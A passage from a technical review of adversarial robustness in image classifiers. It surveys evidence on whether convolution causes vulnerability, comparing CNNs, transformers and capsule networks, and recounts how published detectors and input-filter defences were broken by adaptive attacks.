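It also predicts a limit. Even with unlimited perfect data, robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. Their record network took a little over 10²¹. Since then, MeanSparse has raised the record for the same architecture by only 1.6 points, to the 75.28% in Bunzel's figures. (Another paper from 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), still ranks the network by Bartoldson's team first.)

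To find out where the limit comes from, the team examined the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members tried to classify these attacked images. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, the three members' average accuracy over the whole test set was 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had left them ambiguous or made them look like another class. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

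So some of the network's apparent errors are faults in the test. A budget of 8/255 on a picture 32 pixels wide is sometimes enough to change what people see, especially when the attack targets a robust network. But the agreement at 90% is weaker evidence than it looks. The attacks targeted the network, not the people, so the human figure isn't a robust accuracy in the usual sense. The three people did about 25 points better on the clean versions of these images, but still made mistakes. The predicted plateau also extrapolates a curve many orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, for one family of architectures and one dataset.

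### Patterns that are useful but fragile

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, which suggests that ordinary networks use information that robust ones give up. The faint pixels in the invented example carry such information. They reliably indicate the class, but a small perturbation can reverse them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) called such patterns non-robust features and argued that photographs are full of them.

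Ilyas et al. (2019) tested how training data affects vulnerability by changing the images and then training networks in the ordinary way. For each CIFAR-10 photograph, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network's internal representation of it matched that of the photograph. The new image kept the photograph's label but had, as far as possible, only the features the adversarially trained network used. An ordinary network trained on these images reached about 85% accuracy on clean images and about 48% under attacks with an ℓ2 perturbation of at most 0.25. Ordinary training on the original photographs gave less than 5% accuracy under the same attacks.

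The other dataset consisted of adversarial examples. The team perturbed each photograph until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. A picture that plainly showed a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures classified about 63% of real, unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 10% by chance. In a stricter version, the new label was always the next class in the list, so a network that learned from the visible content would consistently choose the wrong class for real photographs. Accuracy was still about 44%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

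Several researchers replied in the journal *Distill* later that year. Gabriel Goh showed that traces of robust features in the perturbations could account for part of the result with random labels, though not for the stricter version. Eric Wallace compared the experiment to distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs, and showed that a network can learn a lot from another network's wrong answers. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks. A new network trained on them learned nothing useful about real photographs, so at least some adversarial examples are merely errors of a particular network.

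Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such errors exist, but replied that their thesis needed only some adversarial examples to come from useful features. They added that the failure of Nakkiran's examples to transfer supported the link between those features and transfer. Their reply seems right, but it leaves open how much of a typical network's vulnerability comes from useful features and how much from errors, neither of which depends on convolution.

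A year earlier, Jetley, Lord and Torr had reached a similar view by studying the networks themselves, in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018). They looked for directions in which a network's class boundaries curve most sharply. Each direction is a fixed pattern that can be added to any image. For example, adding mild diamond-shaped stripes made a network trained on CIFAR-10 classify images as frogs almost regardless of their content.

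The network also relied mainly on these same directions to classify ordinary images. It could often classify an image when the team kept only the parts that lay along a fairly small number of the most curved directions. Standard attacks concentrated on these directions too, and an attack confined to directions that the network used less needed a larger perturbation. The network's reliance on these directions carried over from training images to test images, so the team warns against describing the problem as overfitting.

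It follows that a defence which removes the vulnerable directions also removes information the network needs. Jetley and colleagues tried this on AlexNet with an input filter that shrank each ImageNet picture and enlarged it again. They first applied perturbations computed for the unfiltered network, then made them longer:

| Picture width after shrinking | Clean accuracy | Predictions changed, original attack | Five times as long | Ten times as long |
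|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 pixels (no shrinking) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 pixels | 55.80% | 32.75% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 100 pixels | 48.10% | 41.65% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

The filter seems to help until the attacker uses a longer perturbation. Even at ten times their original length, the perturbations were at most about 2% as long as the image. An attacker who accounted for the filter when calculating the perturbation did not need the extra length. The trained network still responded as before to the directions the filter let through.

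Jetley and colleagues conclude that real robustness requires a "fundamentally more insightful" use of features, but they don't say whether this should come from a new architecture or new training. All their networks were convolutional and conventionally trained, so the results show what such networks learn but not whether convolution is the cause.

### Networks that ignore too much

A network can also fail by not changing its output when it should. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) changed what images showed while keeping the network's class scores the same. They built an invertible network, which keeps all the information in an image. Its final numbers include the class scores and others that hold the rest of the information. The team combined the class scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran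 the network backwards to produce a picture.

The resulting pictures looked like the second image but received exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The invertible network was about as accurate as a ResNet-18, so poor training doesn't explain the result. A gradient-based version of the attack had nearly the same effect on an ordinary ResNet-152. The fault also appeared in a fully connected network that distinguished two concentric spheres with 100% accuracy. The team could move a point from one sphere to the other without changing its classification.

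Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to cross-entropy, the usual training loss. It rewards the network for getting the class right on the training data. Once a few features are enough for that, the network has no incentive to use the others. Their alternative loss adds a second classifier, which tries to read the class from the numbers that the main classifier ignores. The main network trains to make this impossible, so information about the class has to go into the scores. (They also added a term that models the distribution of the ignored numbers.)

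The test of the new loss used two versions of MNIST, each with an added shortcut. In the first, the position of a single pixel at the left edge revealed the digit. In the second, each digit had its own kind of background texture. The test images lacked the pixel in the first version and had shuffled textures in the second.

| Network and loss | Test error without the pixel | Test error with shuffled textures |
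|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.73% | 59.99% |

The new loss reduced the error by 22 and 14 points when the architecture was held fixed. The paper emphasises larger improvements, but these come from comparing the invertible network with a ResNet, so they combine the effects of the loss and the architecture. Even the best network still made many mistakes. The ResNet in this paper relied on one pixel, whereas in the experiment by Hoffer's team a ResNet failed to pick up a label hidden in the value of a single pixel. Whether a convolutional network picks up a small signal evidently depends on how the signal encodes the class.

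The texture version resembles a tendency of networks trained on photographs. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When a ResNet-50's label matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape only about 22% of the time, compared with about 96% for people. The team then trained the same architecture on copies of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. This network's labels matched the shape about 81% of the time.

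Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that convolutional networks learn shape at least as easily as texture when the training task requires it. The architecture and training objective had small effects on texture bias, while data augmentation, which randomly alters training images, had a much larger one. Standard augmentation crops images aggressively, which often cuts off an object's outline. With milder crops and added colour distortion, noise and blur, networks classified images by shape most of the time.

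Texture bias therefore comes mostly from training, but removing it does not necessarily make a network robust. Training with noise, for example, gave the networks tested by Sutton and colleagues little protection against attacks.

### The remaining gap

Adversarial training remains the most direct remedy, but it is incomplete. At the ℓ∞ budgets above, the best networks on RobustBench lose 18 percentage points of accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, 30 on CIFAR-100 and 17 on ImageNet. Invalid images explain some of the loss on CIFAR-10, but the network that Bartoldson's team tested still classified only 79.49% of the valid images correctly, far below its clean accuracy.

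Nobody has produced a convolutional network that is both accurate and fully robust on colour photographs at these perturbation budgets, so the claim that vulnerability is unavoidable there has not been refuted. The experiments do show that architecture alone doesn't determine how fragile a network is, since changing only the training raised one WideResNet's accuracy under attack from 0% to 66%. The network with the 17-point loss on ImageNet is a transformer, so giving up convolution hasn't closed the gap either.

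## Experiments that compare architectures

Changing how a convolutional network is trained can make it far more robust, but that doesn't show whether another architecture would have been less fragile to begin with. Testing that requires changing the architecture while keeping the data, the training and the attack the same. Singla and colleagues ran several experiments along these lines to see whether their theorems about shift invariance hold for real images.

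### From fully connected to shift-invariant

The first experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothes), because fully connected networks do about as well as convolutional ones on both. The convolutional networks had one layer of filters, circular padding and global average pooling, which together make a network exactly shift-invariant. The fully connected networks had one to three hidden layers. Their shift consistency, which is how often a network gives an image and a randomly shifted copy the same label, was only 16% to 21% on MNIST. The two designs had similar clean accuracy, but the fully connected networks stayed more accurate under PGD attacks, especially at large perturbation budgets.

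Another experiment gradually turned a fully connected network into a convolutional one. The network had 1,000 filters of 28 × 28 pixels, the size of an MNIST image. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the layer is a fully connected one with 1,000 hidden units. Circular padding extends the image beyond its edges with pixels from the opposite side, so each filter can take more positions, and the network averages its responses over all of them. The number of weights doesn't change.

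| Padding, in pixels | 0 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift consistency | 18% | 15% | 30% | 38% | 71% | 98% |

The networks with higher consistency were less robust. This is the best controlled of the team's experiments on real images, and it supports the claim that convolution can increase vulnerability. But the invariance here comes from average pooling, which also produced the fragile total-brightness rule in the example of the white and black dots. Repeating the experiment with max pooling would help to show whether the invariance or the averaging reduces robustness. The filters were also as large as the image, much larger than the 3 × 3 filters of practical networks.

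### Larger networks and their other differences

On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, ResNets had much higher clean accuracy than fully connected networks but lower accuracy under strong attacks. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Singla's team compared networks by how consistently they classify shifted copies of an image. AlexNet scores low for a convolutional network because it passes its last feature maps to fully connected layers, whereas a ResNet pools them.

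| Images | Network | Shift consistency |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNets | above 75% |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Three-layer fully connected network | 29.2% |
| ImageNet | Two large pretrained ResNets | 87.2% and 88.3% |
| ImageNet | Vision transformer, 16-pixel patches | 83.5% |
| ImageNet | Vision transformer, 32-pixel patches | 78.1% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 78.1% |

On both datasets the networks with lower consistency lost accuracy more slowly as the attack grew stronger. That agrees with the theory, but several other things could explain it.

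Differences in clean accuracy may confound the comparison. AlexNet and the fully connected network were less accurate than the ResNets on CIFAR-10, and a network that has learned less may also react less to any change in the image. AlexNet also has fewer layers and larger first filters than a ResNet, so shift consistency is only one of many differences between them. The comparison between the transformers and the large ResNets is fairer because they had the same pretraining data, but the team used existing models rather than training them all with one recipe. The 16-pixel transformer and the smaller ResNet also differ in consistency by only about four points, and it would be surprising if that explained all of a large difference in robustness.

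The attack was also much weaker than AutoAttack, since it took only ten steps from a single random start. A weak attack overstates the robustness of a network whose gradients are a poor guide to its worst-case inputs, and architectures may well differ in how good a guide their gradients are.

### Data on which shift invariance helps

Singla and colleagues also made artificial data on which the result reverses. Each class contained n rows of 2,000 numbers. In one dataset the rows were random but perpendicular to each other. In the other they were sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. The table gives the average ℓ2 length of a successful attack.

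| Data | Network | 50 rows per class | 100 rows per class | 200 rows per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rows | Fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random rows | Convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves | Fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves | Convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

With 50 random rows per class, the attack needed a perturbation less than a third as long on the convolutional network as on the fully connected one. With waves, it needed a perturbation about twice as long on the convolutional network.

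Shifting a random row produces a row unlike any of the others, so a shift-invariant network in effect has to separate up to 2,000 versions of each training example. By contrast, every shifted copy of a wave is a mixture of the same sine and cosine, so the shifts add no new directions to the data. A filter tuned to a wave's frequency can also respond to it wherever it starts.

The fully connected network's results on random rows are close to those of the best flat boundary. If each of the n rows has length 1, that boundary lies at a distance of 1/√(2n) from every row, which is 0.1 for n = 50 and 0.05 for n = 200. Adding rows therefore both increases the number of dimensions and shrinks the margin. To separate these two effects, the team made a third dataset by adding a component of length p to each row, shared by all the rows of a class, which keeps the classes at least √2 × p apart. With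 p = 0, going from 50 to 200 rows reduced the fully connected network's average distance from 0.106 to 0.060. With p = 0.3, it fell only from 0.181 to 0.170, although the number of dimensions grew by the same amount.

So the margin predicts robustness better than the number of dimensions does, at least for fully connected networks. The team didn't run this test on convolutional networks because it couldn't control the margin between all the shifted copies. Shift invariance probably reduces robustness when shifting brings the two classes close together, but we can't tell from these datasets how often that happens with photographs.

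### Batch normalisation and pooling

Other parts of a convolutional network might cause its vulnerability. Batch normalisation, which most ResNets use, rescales each channel of a layer's output to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the current batch of images. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) found in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* that batch normalisation reduced robustness to small adversarial perturbations and to noise by double-digit percentages on five datasets. When they replaced it with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), vulnerability no longer depended on the size of the input.

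Designers can leave batch normalisation out of a convolutional network or add it to a fully connected one, so this fault isn't specific to convolution. It doesn't explain AlexNet's advantage either, because Singla's team found AlexNet much more robust than VGG networks that also lacked batch normalisation.

Downsampling is more closely tied to convolution. Many layers have a stride of 2, so they keep every second value of a feature map and discard the rest. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) cites an earlier finding that moving an image by one pixel can have a 30% chance of changing a network's output. It traces much of the problem to downsampling.

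The six-pixel example from the start shows why. Its feature map was 0 10 5 0 0 0. Keeping the first, third and fifth values gives 0 5 0, which averages 1.67. When the image shifts one place, the map becomes 0 0 10 5 0 0, and the same positions give 0 10 0, which averages 3.33. The average no longer stays the same when the image moves.

In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) blurred the map before downsampling, a standard technique called anti-aliasing. Averaging each value with its right-hand neighbour turns the two maps into 5 7.5 2.5 0 0 0 and 0 5 7.5 2.5 0 0. Downsampling now keeps 5 2.5 0 and 0 7.5 0, which both average 2.5. But Chaman and Dokmanić point out that the next ReLU can make the averages differ again. For example, if it passes only the amount above 4, the rows become 1 0 0 and 0 3.5 0.

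Their own method, adaptive polyphase sampling, doesn't need the blur. It keeps whichever of the possible sets of values has the largest norm. In the example it keeps 10 0 0 from the first map and 0 10 0 from the second, so the averages are equal and stay equal after any ReLU. With circular padding, ResNets that used the method gave shifted copies the same label 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with no loss of accuracy.

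If shift invariance reduces robustness, a shift-invariant ResNet should be easier to attack than an ordinary one. But blurring could also make a network harder to attack, by removing some of the high frequencies that attacks on convolutional networks use. Adaptive sampling avoids this complication and adds no weights, so it would allow a much cleaner test than comparing AlexNet with a ResNet. However, Chaman and Dokmanić studied natural shifts, not adversarial attacks. A shift that a person would not notice can still change many pixel values by more than the usual perturbation budgets allow.

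### Faults that Hoffer's team traced to structure

Hoffer and colleagues attributed their ResNet's failure to use hidden labels to two features of its design. Shared filters average information over the whole image, which can obscure a single-pixel signal, and small filters detect only local detail, so they can miss a signal spread across the image. The team tested six very faint signals. One added a different noise pattern to each class, which allowed a perceptron (a single layer of weighted sums) to classify every image correctly. In another, the class determined the location of two distant pixels with equal values. A standard statistical classifier reached 98.4% accuracy with that signal, but the ResNet did not benefit from any of the six.

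A control experiment by Hoffer's team weakens the structural explanation. The convolutional network easily learned the signal when the label was encoded in one pixel of a blank image, so the architecture can represent the rule and has trouble only when a photograph is also present. This is probably because the network could fit nearly all its training images from their visible content, so using a faint extra clue would have improved the fit very little. Hoffer's team also expected that smaller or larger filters would fix the problem for individual signals, but only if the designer knew in advance what to look for. In this report's terms, the fault looks typical rather than unavoidable, and it concerns missed information, not adversarial perturbations.

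### Capsule networks

Capsule networks replace larger parts of the design. Each group of units, called a capsule, encodes a feature's presence and pose in one vector. The capsule then uses learned matrices to predict the outputs of the capsules above it, and a procedure called routing gives more weight to predictions that agree. Researchers hoped that faking a face would be hard for an attacker if the eyes, nose and mouth all had to agree on where the face was.

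*Matrix capsules with EM routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018) provided early evidence of capsule networks' resistance to adversarial attacks, but later attacks removed much of that advantage. Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) observed in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* that ordinary multi-step attacks require a lot of computation because of routing. They attacked the capsules' predictions directly, before routing combined them, which took less computation and was more effective.

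*Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) identified five differences between capsule and convolutional networks and tested them separately. Routing and the learned matrices, which were supposed to matter most, could reduce robustness. Ordinary convolutional networks that borrowed only the helpful parts did better than the capsule network. The tests covered rotated or stretched digits, overlapping digits and the quality of the internal representation, so they undermine the general claim that capsule networks are more robust but provide little evidence about adversarial examples. Most capsule networks also begin with convolutional layers, which makes them a poor test of doing without convolution.

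### Vision transformers

Vision transformers differ more from convolutional networks. Each layer updates every patch of the image with a weighted sum of information from all the others, so a patch in one corner can affect one in the opposite corner in a single layer. An operation called self-attention computes the weights from the content of the patches.

Early comparisons, including that of Singla and colleagues, found transformers more robust than convolutional networks. In their review *In Transformer We Trust?*, Mondal and Jagtap (2026) object that many of these comparisons set large, heavily pretrained transformers against smaller convolutional networks. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) corrected for this in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* by comparing a ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, under matched training. The ResNet could match or beat the transformer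 against PGD attacks. Mahmood, Mahmood and van Dijk (2021) found that strong white-box attacks reduced the accuracy of both transformers and convolutional networks to almost zero.

Convolutional networks and transformers fail in different ways. Mondal and Jagtap report that adversarial examples made for one transfer poorly to the other, so combining the two improves robustness against an attacker who lacks the weights. Transformers are more vulnerable to attacks that alter the phase of an image's frequencies, which determines where edges and shapes appear. But they are more accurate on ImageNet-A, a collection of unusual, unaltered photographs that are hard for networks to classify, where they reached 28.1% accuracy, compared with 6.5% for similar convolutional networks.

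Even that advantage may not hold against newer convolutional networks. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows many design choices from transformers but not self-attention. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) found in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* that ConvNeXt was as reliable as the best transformers on unfamiliar kinds of images, and sometimes more reliable, though neither was clearly better overall.

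ConvNeXt is also nearly as robust as the Swin transformer after adversarial training. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained both on ImageNet for *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, RobustBench lists 58.5% robust accuracy for their large ConvNeXt and 59.6% for their large Swin, and 55.8% and 56.2% for the next size down. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, improved both families by adding convolution. They replaced the first step, which cuts the image into patches, with a short stack of convolutional layers. This made the networks more robust at the budget used in training and helped even more against attacks in other norms. Their modified ConvNeXt had the highest ℓ∞ robustness across a range of sizes, and their modified transformer did best against attacks in the other norms. If convolution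 were the main source of vulnerability, adding more of it should have made the networks less robust.

More recent results still conflict. Luo's thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2025), ranks transformers above most convolutional networks. It divides an image's frequencies into bands and estimates how much each band contributes to a network's predictions using the Shapley value, a game-theory method for sharing credit among players. Networks that rely more on low frequencies score higher. Three transformer-based networks scored well, but so did EfficientNet, which is convolutional.

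The score correlates with error rates under FGSM and PGD, but it is an indirect measure, and Luo notes that low-frequency attacks can also fool networks. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so differences in training could explain part of the ranking. One of the three high-scoring networks, MaxViT, combines attention with convolutional layers.

*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse on CIFAR-10. Every adversarial training method tested worked worse on the transformer ViT-B/16 than on convolutional networks. With two of the methods, DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, had 61% and 63% accuracy under AutoAttack (ℓ2 budget of 0.5), while the transformer had 52% and 49%. The transformer also had lower clean accuracy.

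The paper gives two reasons. Transformers have no built-in preference for local patterns, so they need more data than CIFAR-10 provides. Their gradients are also noisier. The average gradient length varied from batch to batch by 34.5% of its mean for the transformer, compared with 24.7% for ResNet-18 and 26.8% for DenseNet-121. If noisy gradients also mislead an attacker, the early comparisons that relied on short PGD attacks could have overstated the robustness of transformers.

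These results conflict less than they seem to, because Luo scored large pretrained networks by the frequencies they use, whereas Wei and colleagues trained networks on a small dataset against an attacker. When both families receive strong adversarial training on ImageNet, they differ by about a percentage point or less at a given size, which is small compared with the effect of adversarial training.

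### How much design alone can change

In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) tested a wider range of architectures than a comparison of a few famous networks can cover. They attacked every distinct design in a standard set of small CIFAR-10 networks built from repeated cells. Each of a cell's six connections can be a 3 × 3 convolution, a 1 × 1 convolution, average pooling, a direct copy or nothing. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, of which 6,466 are distinct designs.

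Among networks with the same number of weights, robust accuracy averaged over the attacks ranged from 20% to 41%. Rearranging the same few operations can therefore double robust accuracy without any change in training. But all the networks come from one convolutional family, so the range shows how much design choices matter within convolutional networks, not whether convolution makes them less robust than the alternatives. The averages also obscure how quickly accuracy falls at larger perturbation budgets, where accuracy after ordinary training is usually very low.

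### A mechanism that different designs share

If convolutional networks and transformers are about equally vulnerable, their vulnerability may have a shared cause. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the cause is interference between features. A layer often represents more features than it has dimensions. It can do this by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap, which is known as superposition. Interference results because changing one feature also changes the values the network computes for others.

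In a small example, three classes share two dimensions, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71), an arrangement taken from the paper. The layer multiplies each class's direction by the input's evidence for that class and adds the results. Each class's score is the component of this sum along its direction. If the evidence is 0.8, 0.9 and 0, the first two classes score 0.8 and 0.9, so the network correctly picks the second.

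Now add 0.1 of evidence for the third class. The second class still has the most evidence, but the scores become

0.8 + 0.71 × 0.1 = 0.87 and 0.9 − 0.71 × 0.1 = 0.83,

and the network switches to the first class. With three dimensions and perpendicular directions, the extra evidence would have changed only the third score.

Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on tasks of this kind and attacked them with PGD. The perturbations matched those they had calculated from the overlaps, with cosines between 0.92 and 0.97. With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. The overlaps also affected how often attacks transferred between networks. When the training data forced separately trained networks into nearly the same arrangement of directions, 98% of attacks on one worked on another, compared with 5% when the arrangement was free to vary.

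To test image classifiers, the team put a narrow layer just before the output and varied its width. They used the overlaps to predict how an attack on one class would affect the scores of classes other than its source and target, then compared the predictions with the actual effects. The table gives the correlation between the two for CIFAR-10. MLP-Mixer combines image patches using fully connected layers, without attention or ordinary convolution.

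| Network | Narrow layer of 2 dimensions | Narrow layer of 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.70 | 0.15 |

The same pattern appeared in all three designs, so the interference doesn't depend on convolution. But these correlations describe the form of an attack, not how easily it succeeds. The transformer's robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255 was 11.5% with the narrowest layer and 13.8% with the widest, so removing most of the interference from the last layer hardly helped. The authors take this small difference as evidence that reduced capacity isn't the cause of the vulnerability. Superposition earlier in the network could still matter, and the authors claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

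Robustness may also develop similarly across architectures. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, build on an earlier finding that some networks become more robust long after their test accuracy stops improving. In a fully connected network with residual connections, a ResNet-18, vision transformers and small language models, this late gain in robustness coincided with a few internal values growing to many times the size of the rest. They argue that these large values move an image's internal representation away from the points where ReLUs switch on or off, so a small perturbation switches fewer ReLUs.

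When Fahradyan and colleagues set the four largest values in a small vision transformer to zero, the share of predictions that survived an attack fell from 39.8% to 21.9%. Zeroing four random values lowered it only to 38.8%. But removing the large values also cut clean accuracy from 72% to 59%, so some of the drop may reflect general damage. A purely linear classifier has no switching points and is still easy to attack, so distance from switching points doesn't guarantee robustness.

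### Monkeys and people

Convolutional networks can also be compared with primate vision. Neurons in the early visual cortex respond to small parts of the scene, much as filters do, but neurons at different positions need not have identical weights. People also seem far less vulnerable than networks, so many researchers hoped that imitating the brain would produce robust classifiers.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested that idea in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. They developed a way to design small image changes that disturb the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual system, and recorded the neurons' responses. Individual neurons were about as sensitive as units in adversarially trained networks, so a representation no more robust than those networks' own may be enough for animals to see very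 well. But the study did not test what the monkeys recognised in the images. The brain could combine many sensitive neurons into a stable judgement. If so, imitating single neurons would miss what makes primate vision robust.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether perturbations that fooled several networks at once also affected people's judgements. The perturbations had an ℓ∞ size of up to 32/255, four times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. People saw the altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second, which left them little chance to correct a first impression, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations made them choose the wrong class more often. The same perturbations had less effect when turned upside down before being added to the pictures, so the errors weren't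 only due to a loss of picture quality.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. People saw two altered versions of one picture and had to say, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the picture showed no cat. They chose the version that an attack had pushed towards "cat" reliably more often than the 50% expected by chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2/255. The effect on people was a slight bias in a forced choice, whereas a perturbation of similar size can make an ordinary network confidently label an elephant as a clock. The team attributes the bias that people and networks share more to statistical patterns in natural images, to which both are sensitive, than to the details of any network's architecture.

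## The record of defences broken by attackers with model access

An add-on defence, such as a detector or an input filter, usually stops the attacks its designers tried. It faces a harder test when someone who knows how it works attacks it again. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that had failed a later test by early 2025.

### Attacking the network and its defence together

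An ordinary attack follows the gradient of the classifier alone, whereas an adaptive attack treats the classifier and the defence as one function.

An invented example shows how much an attacker can gain by knowing the defence. Suppose an attacker can change an image in two ways, by amounts a and b. The network gives a wrong label once 4a + 3b reaches 1, and a detector raises an alarm whenever a is larger than b. The shortest attack on the network alone has a = 0.16 and b = 0.12, which is a length of 0.2, and the detector catches it. An attacker who knows about the detector can use a = b = 1/7 instead, which also causes a wrong label but raises no alarm, and its length of 0.202 is only 1% greater. Knowing the defence doesn't guarantee success, however. A detector that raised an alarm whenever 4a + 3b exceeded 0.9 would catch every attack that causes a wrong label.

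Some defences include a step with no usable gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call the result obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Suppose a filter rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. Changing a pixel from 0.52 to 0.53 doesn't change what the network receives, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But the filter never changes a pixel by more than 0.05, so the attacker can run the real filter on the image and compute the gradient as if the filter had returned the image unchanged. Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors matter little.

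A defence that makes random choices also obscures the gradient, because the gradient changes each time, but attackers can recover a useful direction by averaging over many draws. Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence passes the image through a long chain of computations, and attackers have found ways to approximate or bypass the chain. In all these cases, the defence disrupts only the usual method of finding the network's weaknesses and leaves the network as fragile as before.

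### Ten detectors, and combinations of detectors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection schemes from seven papers of the previous year. They counted an attack as successful only if the scheme caught no more than half of the adversarial images, even when it was allowed to flag half of all ordinary images by mistake. All ten schemes failed by this standard.

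Their measure was the extra ℓ2 length that an adaptive attack needed, compared with an attack on the unprotected network:

| What the detector uses | Extra length, MNIST | Extra length, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| An extra class for adversarial examples | 10% | 8% |
| A second network that inspects the image | 11% | 24% |
| A second network that reads the classifier's inner layers | not tested | 34% |
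| Similarity to training images in the last hidden layer | 85% | 0% |
| Disagreement among randomly thinned copies of the network | 85% | 95% |
| Five other schemes | 0% | 0% |

The extra class resembles the one that Nguyen's team added to LeNet for fooling images. It caught 98.5% of strong attacks computed for the unprotected network. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average length of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

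The defence that did best overall runs the network repeatedly, each time with a random half of certain units switched off, and flags the input if the answers vary too much. The adaptive attack looked for a perturbation that would fool many of these reduced networks at once, and it worked 98% of the time on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations were about twice as large as usual but often still invisible.

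Another scheme failed because it relied on a quirk of the MNIST data. Adversarial digits differed from real ones in their last principal components, the directions in which the training images vary least. In MNIST, those directions mostly describe the border pixels, which are almost always black. Ordinary attacks changed these pixels, but an attacker could easily leave them unchanged. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, where the borders aren't blank.

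These failures left open whether several weak defences might be strong together. In the same year, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues) tested three combinations. Two had components that their designers had chosen to complement each other, and the third combined three independent detectors. The team drew 100 random test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and attacked those that the network classified correctly.

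One combination of defences, feature squeezing, compares the network's outputs for the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the outputs differ widely. When its designers tested it against attacks that ignored the defence, it distinguished ordinary images from adversarial ones with 99.74% accuracy. He et al. first attacked each part separately. Reducing CIFAR-10 images to three bits per colour raised the average length of the adversarial change from 0.214 to 0.945, which was still too small to notice. Smoothing didn't help, as the average was 0.205.

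All three combinations failed against adaptive attacks. Evading the three detectors together took hardly more distortion than evading the strongest one alone. He et al. suggest that this is because an adversarial example built to evade one detector often evades others too.

### The nine defences at one conference

Athalye's team drew the defences for its 2018 study from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. It chose those that claimed robustness against an attacker with model access, leaving out two with mathematical guarantees and one that claimed only to resist attackers without access. Nine remained, although one of them was proposed as a way to study adversarial examples and not as a defence.

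Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated six completely and one in part, within the perturbation budget that each paper had set. For four of them, the accuracy under attack fell as follows:

| Defence | Images | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations, strongest version | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
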